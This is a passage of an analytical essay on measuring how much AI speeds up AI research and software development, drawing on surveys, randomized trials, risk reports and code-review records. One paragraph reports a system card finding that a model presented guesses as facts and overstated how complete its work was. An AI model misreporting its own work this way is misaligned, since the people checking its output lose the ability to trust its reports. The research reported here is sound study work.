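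A commenter also objected that SlowCorp could not finish a large training run, since these usually take more than a week. A company that had always worked under these limits would have learned to train its models in a day and to automate much of the routine search for good settings. So part of SlowCorp's loss comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp would not get a matching gain.

Another commenter warned that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. The forecasters replied that even under a harsh penalty for parallel work, having 50 times as many workers would multiply speed by 50^0.4, or about five, on top of the gain from faster thinking. Their guess of a twentyfold speedup already allows for a lot of waste, since AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp,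 and better researchers.

No step at AutomatedCorp requires a human. The comparison therefore concerns how much a shortage of computing power would hold back a company without people, and it does not help predict when such a company could exist.

### A fourfold gain for Anthropic's staff?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported a gain of 50 percent.

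Greenblatt disputed the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April. He distinguishes several things that it could mean:

- **Serial labour acceleration.** AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking.
- **Parallel labour acceleration.** AI helps as much as if the company had four times as many similar employees. This is worth much less, for the reasons that Brooks gave.
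- **Current work acceleration.** Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if much of that work was barely worth doing.

In the first sense, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 times, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would say a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the number was 4, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey, cited in Anthropic's February risk report, as weak evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

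In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate AI's effect on researchers' output from the amount of code produced instead of from opinions. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

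The result hardly changes with other values of σ, because the amount of code also reveals how people divide their time:

| σ between code and other work | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time still spent coding | Researcher's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The first row tests whether other human work strictly limits how much code researchers can produce. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, researchers would soon spend all their time on it, and the amount of code could at most double. It rose eightfold, so either the bottleneck is not that strict or much of the new code is of little use. Kwa considers the second possibility, and his estimate falls to about 2 if AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing. His central estimate is 2.5,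 and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his reasoning.

### From people's output to progress in AI

Even a true fourfold gain for researchers would not make AI progress four times faster, because they also need computers. Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of AI research is

research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. He also guesses that about two-thirds of all progress in AI comes from research of this kind and the other third from larger training runs, which he assumes continue at their usual pace. With C held at 1, total progress then speeds up by (2/3)·L^0.55 + 1/3.

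| Serial labour acceleration (L) | Where the figure comes from | Speedup of AI research | Speedup of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, April | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, July | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey, taken literally | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | What it takes to double AI progress | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 | Ten times the survey figure | 7.6 | 5.4 |

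The last row matters because Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. The company's safety policy treats such a doubling, if AI causes it, as a threshold for serious risk, and Anthropic put itself well short of that. Greenblatt is very sceptical of the estimate, since on his numbers a 40-fold gain would speed up progress more than fivefold. In a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a doubling takes a roughly eightfold acceleration of labour. These estimates are too far apart to support a confident forecast, but all of them put the gain in overall progress well below the gain in people's output.

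### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its August risk report, Anthropic still found no doubling, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It added that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The model often presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and failed to verify important claims, so a person still has to check what it produces.

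AI is getting better at choosing the next step in research, but humans still do part of this work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model proposed a better next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen a good next step, the models proposed a better one only about 20 percent of the time.

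The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing test results, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

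This contradicts Anthropic less than it may seem to. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, just under the threshold. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

A speedup of 1.8 also doesn't fit the earlier estimates well. In Greenblatt's formula it corresponds to a labour acceleration of about 4, well above his guess in April and Kwa's in July. AI may have improved that much by October, but the formula's constants could also be wrong, or test scores may overstate progress.

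METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so models could improve at them faster than at open-ended work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even a perfect measure of the pace of progress would not show how much of the remaining time is spent on human decisions and how much on experiments. To show that, a company would have to publish the schedules of its research projects, including the waits.

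### Computing power

Computing power is the main non-human limit on AI research. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought's set of interviews with AI researchers, includes computing power for large experiments and the time experiments take to run among the potential bottlenecks. Small experiments need less computing power, but some new methods work only at a small scale and others only at a large one. Anthropic expects that if AI ever builds its own successors, computing power and better algorithms will determine the pace of development.

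Greenblatt's formula puts no ceiling on how fast research can go, because it sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing at 1, but the returns to faster labour fall quickly. If labour became 20 times faster and computing stayed the same, research would go about five times faster. He considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give a speedup of 2.5 to 8 times. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30 times, so it is of little use for multipliers of 250 or 2,000.

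Those multipliers would require AI to get far more out of each chip. One argument in the discussion of snewman's post is that a typical employee of an AI company probably uses computing a tenth as effectively as the best one. An AI whose lead over the best employee was twice that gap, counted in factors of ten, would use computing 100 times as effectively as that employee. Nobody knows whether skill at choosing experiments extends that far beyond the best people.

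METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Kwa estimates that the supply of computing is also growing about threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that growth would make research 1.6 times faster even if researchers got no extra help from AI.

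## Trials, time studies and surveys

Greenblatt's formula and the multipliers in AI 2027 rely heavily on guesses about how much AI helps. Amdahl's formula requires values for k (AI's speed on its part of the work) and h (the human share). Randomized trials can measure k for a particular task, because chance decides who works with AI. People usually measure h with time studies, in which an observer records how someone spends the working day. Surveys ask workers to estimate the combined effect.

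### Coding trials up to early 2025

In a 2023 experiment, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server. Those with an AI assistant finished in 56 percent less time, so k was about 2.3. The task was small, required no knowledge of existing code, and resembled much of the material models are trained on.

Cui and colleagues pooled three field experiments on the real work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics company. They found that developers with an AI assistant submitted 26 percent more changes, with larger gains for recent hires. But they measured only throughput and did not time the work. The number of changes can rise without any gain in productivity if developers split their work into smaller pieces.

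Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, which makes k about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

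Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they had to prompt the AI, wait for it and check its work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9 percent of their time.

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows how a poor measure can mislead. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take. Counting lines would have shown a large gain from AI, even though the work took longer with it.

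### Trials with newer models

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out AI having had no effect. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

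METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin toss ruled out AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks removes the largest values of k from the data.

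The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Coding agents also made working time harder to record. Developers often did unrelated work while an agent was running, so a task's elapsed time no longer matched the hours they spent on it.

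A newer design compares two AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup.

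That figure compares two models, so it leaves out whatever time Opus 4.6 had already saved. It also counts only the hours the person worked, which makes it unusually relevant to human bottlenecks. The human time needed for the same result fell by 45 percent when the model improved, so nearly half of those eight hours was not a fixed requirement of the task.

| Trial | Work | Change in working time | k |
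|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A very basic web server | −56% | 2.3 |
| Early 2025 | Familiar open-source projects | +19% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | Open-source projects | −18% | 1.2 |
| Late 2025, new recruits | Open-source projects | −4% | 1.04 |
| November 2026 | Making a fine-tuning program faster | −45% against an older model | 1.8 against an older model |

The table can't show a trend because the tasks and the people differ so much. A series of trials could show one if researchers gave the same task to similar people every year.

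### From one task to a whole project

The k for one task applies only to that task's share of the project. Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median developer spent 52 minutes a day writing code, about 11 percent of a 40-hour week. If nothing else changed, coding 2.3 times faster, as in the web-server trial, would make the whole week's work go 1.07 times faster, and infinitely fast coding would make it go 1.12 times faster. Current agents also help with testing, reading and planning, so the real gain may be much larger, but a trial of coding alone can't measure it.

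Trials also usually leave out waiting time. Becker and colleagues counted the hours that developers worked on a task before and after a colleague's review, but not any days they spent waiting for it. They also asked for tasks of at most two hours, which involve far fewer handovers and decisions than a six-month project.

Small trials also have little effect on people outside them. Sixteen developers spread over several large projects barely lengthen the queue for review. When a whole company adopts AI, everyone's extra changes go to the same reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that review became a bottleneck for AI agents.

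People also change what they do when AI speeds up some of their tasks. METR (May 2026) separated three measures of uplift, its term for AI's effect. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week reading and thinking, where AI is no help, and ten hours making charts, which AI speeds up tenfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two activities, is 1, the researcher divides the week as before and makes ten times as many charts.

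| Measure | Work compared | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | The week's work before AI | 40 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Uplift in value | Work as valuable as the new week's | 71 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Uplift on new tasks | The new week's work, with all the charts | 130 | 40 | 3.3 |

The middle figure is 10^0.25, because charts take a quarter of the time. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out a model in which the three measures always come in this order. With AI, the researcher could have done more of everything in the old proportions, and would choose a different mix only if it was at least as valuable. Without AI, nobody would make all those charts by hand if something equally useful took less time. Cunningham and Whitfill call cases "Cadillac tasks" when uplift on new tasks far exceeds uplift in value.

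Amdahl's formula gives the smallest of the three figures because it compares the times taken to produce the same finished result. When h is 0.75 and k is 10, the speedup is 1.3. The largest figure, 3.3, is what Greenblatt calls current work acceleration.

### What a human check catches

These trials compare people who have AI with people who have no AI or an older model. To find out what a human check adds, researchers would have to give the same tasks to AI alone and to AI with a human checker, then compare the quality of the results and the time taken. Tests in which people judge AI's unaided work partly answer this, because they show how much a checker would reject.

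In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

METR's *Notes* describe an earlier test, from March, of code that AI agents had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All of the code had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the maintainers, who decide what goes into each project, would have refused about half of it. This counts against relying on automatic tests alone, though William Martin's system also has several models review each change. Maintainers may also refuse code that works. Becker and colleagues found that agents in early 2025 could often get the main function right but left out documentation or tests.

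Rejections increase the time it takes to use AI, as they do in Demirer's model of chains. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and each AI attempt takes 20 minutes of prompting and checking. If AI always succeeded, the speedup, k, would be 6. If a checker rejects half of the attempts, each success takes 40 minutes on average and k is 3. A company that stops checking brings k back to 6, but half of the work it ships is work its own staff would have rejected.

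Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of requests, for instance to have it clarified, checked or revised. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request needed more expertise. The messages can't show how often a scientist read an answer carefully and found nothing wrong, or tested it in the laboratory.

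None of this evidence measures how often checkers do harm by overruling AI when it is right. A direct comparison of AI alone with AI plus a checker would also count those mistakes, which matter more as AI improves.

### Timing the physicians

The usual way to estimate h is to measure how professionals spend their day. In a 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, observers with stopwatches followed 57 American physicians in four specialties for a total of 430 hours. The physicians spent 27 percent of the day face to face with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work.

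If only the time with patients needs a physician, h is 0.27 and the ceiling on the speedup is 3.7. If AI takes over the records and desk work but nothing else, 51 percent of the day remains and the ceiling is 2.0. If AI instead makes that work three times faster, the speedup is 1.5.

All three figures concern throughput, the number of patients a physician can treat in a day. The time a patient spends getting care also includes waits for appointments and test results, which the stopwatches didn't measure.

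One essayist used such figures to calculate limits on how much AI could speed things up, but abandoned those limits in August 2026, arguing that nobody has ever measured the human share the argument needs. Time studies record what people did, which may be more or less than the work required. The physician study was about burnout, so its observers had no reason to ask whether a 20-minute consultation could have taken ten.

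This can shift the ceiling in either direction. If half of the time with patients is customary rather than necessary, the necessary part is only 13.5 percent of the day and the ceiling rises to 7.4. But if half of the paperwork is pointless, the clinic could drop it without any AI. The day would then shrink by a quarter, time with patients would take up 36 percent of what was left, and AI could speed up the shorter day by at most a factor of 2.8.

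The ceiling on the speedup can also depend on how the human step is defined. On surgical wards, nurses spend between 40 and 56 percent of their shift on direct patient care, but only 31 percent of the shift at the bedside. The ceiling ranges from 1.8 to 3.2, depending on which figure is used for h.

A task that the law requires a person to do may also take very little of their time. A radiologist has to sign every report, but signing takes seconds. If AI did the reading and tripled the radiologist's speed, the process would still be legal.

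The objection is a good reason not to treat 3.7 as a permanent limit. It is a weaker reason not to use the figure for the next few years, because habits limit an organisation for as long as they last. A clinic that always books 20 minutes per patient will see three patients an hour, whether or not their care requires that much time.

### Looking for the most efficient clinic

The essayist proposes measuring the organisations that need the least human time. Economists have had methods for this since the late 1970s. Data envelopment analysis compares each organisation with others that produce at least as much, to see how little input that output requires. Stochastic frontier analysis estimates a line of best practice and attributes part of each organisation's distance from it to luck and errors in the data. Researchers have applied these methods to hospitals, bank branches and public libraries,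 but according to the essayist, they have never used them to find out how little human time a job needs.

For physicians, the study would go like this:

1. Define the result, such as a patient whose problem has been resolved, instead of counting hours or appointments.
2. Record how much time with a physician each result takes, at many practices.
3. Find the practices that need the least, allowing for how ill their patients are.
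4. Repeat the study as AI spreads, to see whether that minimum falls.

Suppose physicians spend 20 minutes with each patient at the average practice and 12 at the best one. Then at least 40 percent of the time spent with patients at the average practice is avoidable. The necessary part is at most 16 percent of the physician's day, which raises the ceiling on the speedup from 3.7 times to at least 6.2 times.

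The estimates need the words "at most" and "at least" because even the best practice in the sample may be wasteful. They also can't reflect a clinic fully reorganised around AI until one exists. Careful measurement matters too, since a practice that rushes its patients looks efficient until those patients come back. The choice between the two methods matters less, though their scores for the same laboratories can differ by five points.

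Such a study would measure hours of work. For a research or construction project, where much of the delay is waiting, it would also have to record when each step started and finished.

### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of this time back into research.

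If a scientist works 45 hours a week and AI saves seven of them, the same work now takes 38 hours, a speedup of 1.18. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI's output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it has a speedup of 1.13.

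About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. One would expect backlogs to grow if AI speeds up the early steps of research but not the later ones.

But equipment and materials limit many of those later steps as much as people do. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that physical experiments or data collection held up nearly a quarter of the scientists, and closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. The survey is therefore better evidence for bottlenecks in general than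 for human ones.

In an interview with Gamble, Codreanu said that people will still have to validate AI's results in the short and medium term. In mathematics that can mean reading a proof, but in biology it often means running the experiment. When it does, checking the AI's result and waiting for the laboratory are the same step, so an estimate of the delay that counts them separately will be too high.

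A longer backlog could help science, since a laboratory that tests 20 ideas a year may discover more if it can choose them from 200 instead of 40. Codreanu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the extra hypotheses, so their survey can't show whether this is happening. About half of the scientists said AI encourages safer projects in their own work, which could offset some of the benefit.

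### Why self-reports run high

Most of the survey's authors work at Google or Google DeepMind. They recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. The larger problem is that people struggle to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. The developers in Becker's trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points. An error that large would exceed the seven hours the scientists reported saving, which is about 16 percent of a 45-hour week. Scientists using 2026 models may estimate much more accurately than those developers did, but a survey can't establish that.

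Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and students, about AI's effect on their work. The median answer to the question about speed was that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2. Cunningham and Whitfill's model predicts that the speed estimate will be higher than the value estimate if people answer the speed question with their new tasks in mind.

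METR doubts even the lower figures. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

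The surveys probably overstate the speedup and the late-2025 trial probably understates it, because enthusiasts are more likely to answer a survey about AI and less likely to join a trial that restricts its use. The true figure may still lie outside the range between them, since they covered different people, tasks and models.

METR also asked how much of their salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 percent, though the answers varied enormously and some people offered more than they earn. In a future survey, METR would like to give the answers real consequences by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

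## Company records: what happened to software output

Trials and surveys mostly measure individual tasks, so they can't show how much customers benefit from the time saved. In software, researchers can follow the work further because developers' tools record the date of nearly every step. A developer writes code and saves it in small batches called commits. When a change is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review it. A reviewer comments, asks for corrections or approves the change, which then merges into the project's main code once approved. From time to time, the team publishes a release, a numbered version for people to use.

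Software is also a good test because developers adopted AI earlier than most professions, and because few of the steps after coding depend on laboratories, factories or permits. If the amount of finished software grows more slowly than the amount of code, people are a likely cause, although automated tests and build systems can also delay releases.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which arrived in early 2025, edit files and run programs while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which came a few months later, work on a task independently and submit a finished pull request.

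The study matches each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been about as active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so the comparison developer had to be busy too. The one-year gap makes it less likely that the comparison developer was already using the same kind of tool undetected. The effects below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, after the initial burst of experimenting.

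| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The first three columns of figures give the effect of one kind of tool by itself. The study's best-known result, that 180 percent more commits led to only 30 percent more releases, comes from the last column and describes a developer who has adopted all three. It compares slightly different things. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release, so the 180 percent adds up three effects and the 30 percent only two. Leaving those agents out reduces the rise in commits to 145 percent, which is still almost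 five times the rise in releases. (Some of their help may be in the 30 percent anyway, because the sample for interactive agents includes people who also used autonomous ones.)

Agents write wordier code, which inflates the first row. But the effect of autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion, shrinks in much the same way from lines to releases.

The percentages are also averages over individuals, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a developer who goes from 50 to 100. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, so total work on GitHub grew by less than the percentages in the table.

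Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI to check whether busy spells explain the gains. Developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Commits by subscribers to GitHub's paid plan spiked briefly, with no lasting effect. Even if busy spells caused the whole Docker effect, most of the 109 percent gain for interactive agents would remain.

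The release figures are less reliable. Most developers had published nothing in the weeks before adoption and dropped out of that comparison. Adopters of Claude Code published 29 percent more releases, but the change was close to zero for adopters of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A team that publishes monthly will publish twelve versions a year, however fast it codes. Demirer and colleagues disclose that Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, pays Demirer and Musolff as research consultants.

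### What an elasticity of 0.25 implies

To explain why the gains shrink, the study models software as a stack of stages. Each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort: turning lines into a working file, for instance, or commits into a pull request. Suppose the stage below produces A times as much as before and people put in the same effort. The stage then produces more by a factor of

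(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily a stage relies on the output from below, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort.

Demirer and colleagues estimated θ and σ from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing code. Starting from its 3.28-fold rise in lines of code, they applied the formula five times in succession and found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 (so ρ = −3) best matched the measured gains at the five later stages. The last column of the table below applies the same formula to an unlimited supply of code.

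| Stage | Measured gain | Model | Model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 50.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

In this model, unlimited free code would raise releases by only 9.5 percent, and autocomplete has already delivered nearly all of that gain. A single stage with these values could multiply output by at most 1.59, the same limit the weak-link formula gives for a human share of 25 percent when workers cannot move. With five such stages in a row, the limit falls to about 1.1.

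Interactive agents increased releases by 20 percent, while the model would predict about 9 percent if they had helped only with writing code. Demirer and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising a change for the reviewer. A tool that helps modestly with those stages can therefore increase the output of finished software more than one that multiplies the amount of code.

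The 0.25 is a rough estimate. It comes from fitting two numbers to five measurements, assuming that every stage has the same θ and σ, and the fit is poor for pull requests. The model also assumes that developers don't move from coding to reviewing, and the study calls the model highly stylised.

A blog post with the same title as the study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), puts the results into Amdahl's formula instead, with the rise in commits as k and the rise in releases as the overall speedup. For autocomplete, these are 1.36 and 1.10, which implies that AI sped up 35 percent of the work. The figures for interactive agents imply 32 percent. The human share is then about two-thirds, which limits the overall speedup to about 1.5. This limit is far above 1.1, partly because under Amdahl's formula, the time saved on coding can go into the remaining steps. A team that can reassign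 its developers should expect a limit closer to 1.5.

### From releases to users

New software releases have risen on some platforms, though publishing an app doesn't mean that anybody will use it. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New Android apps declined for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to 60,000 a month. The numbers changed little on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

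For the three app stores, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals stayed flat for iPhone and Android and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

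Either the extra apps are worse, or people have limited attention and did not discover them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If attention is the problem, some real companies face the same limit as Płaza's imaginary one, whose users can absorb only seven new features a week. But ratings and downloads are crude measures, since an app that a teacher makes for one class may be very useful and still get few downloads. The app stores also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves or for business customers.

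### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton study company records from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The records include code, calendars and issues. An issue is a ticket that describes a piece of work, and a team closes it once the work is running for users. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton use the firms that adopted later, or not at all, to estimate what would probably have happened without AI.

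*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) sets out the new figures from the paper's 14 November 2026 update, which added five more months of data.

| Effect of AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished issues | no clear change, at most +12% | +14%, borderline |

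Finished issues are a better measure of output than releases, because a monthly schedule doesn't fix their number. Teams could still have started writing bigger issues, which would hide a gain. To check, Chen and Stratton trained software to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

According to Woodruff, the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56 percent. Changes waited 60 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 59 percent longer and drew 39 percent more comments. The firms had also moved people from coding to review, with coding labour falling by an estimated 23 percent and review labour rising by 43 percent. If the hours added to review equalled the hours cut from coding, engineers used to spend almost two hours coding for every hour of review and now spend about equal time on each.

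That shift still did not clear the review queue, partly because reviewers are hard to replace. In 83 percent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so new hires can't take over much of the queue right away.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had expected hurried reviewers to approve AI-written code without checking it properly, but concedes that this did not happen at the typical firm. He thinks developers are submitting more code of lower quality, but about as many bugs get through as before because reviewers catch the extra ones, which causes the delay. That seems a fair interpretation, but the number of bug reports is a poor guide to serious failures, and the study has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed did mention outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required senior approval for such code.

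They also use their model to simulate the next five years. If review stays as slow as it is now, software output rises by 58 percent by 2031, or about 10 percent a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341 percent, or about 35 percent a year. The simulation assumes these review speeds, so it estimates how much output would gain from faster review, but not how likely review is to speed up.

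### One firm's order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for AI coding tools without limits and gave the researchers its records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

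The company reached the target in the tenth month. Its developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then rose further as they used it more. The study's main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026, compared with colleagues in the same month. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide rise that the study can't attribute to a specific cause.

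Even the 1.46 is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 percent, and neither figure clearly differs from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, because they attribute most of the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to adoption. That is plausible, but data from a single company can't prove the stricter estimates wrong.

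The study also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features per developer rose by a factor of 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These results make it unlikely that developers cheated to meet the target, but they don't show that the added code was worth having. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

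The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. Under the queueing arithmetic, that is enough to overwhelm anyone who was previously busy more than half of the time. The company kept up by taking people out of part of the process:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
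| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

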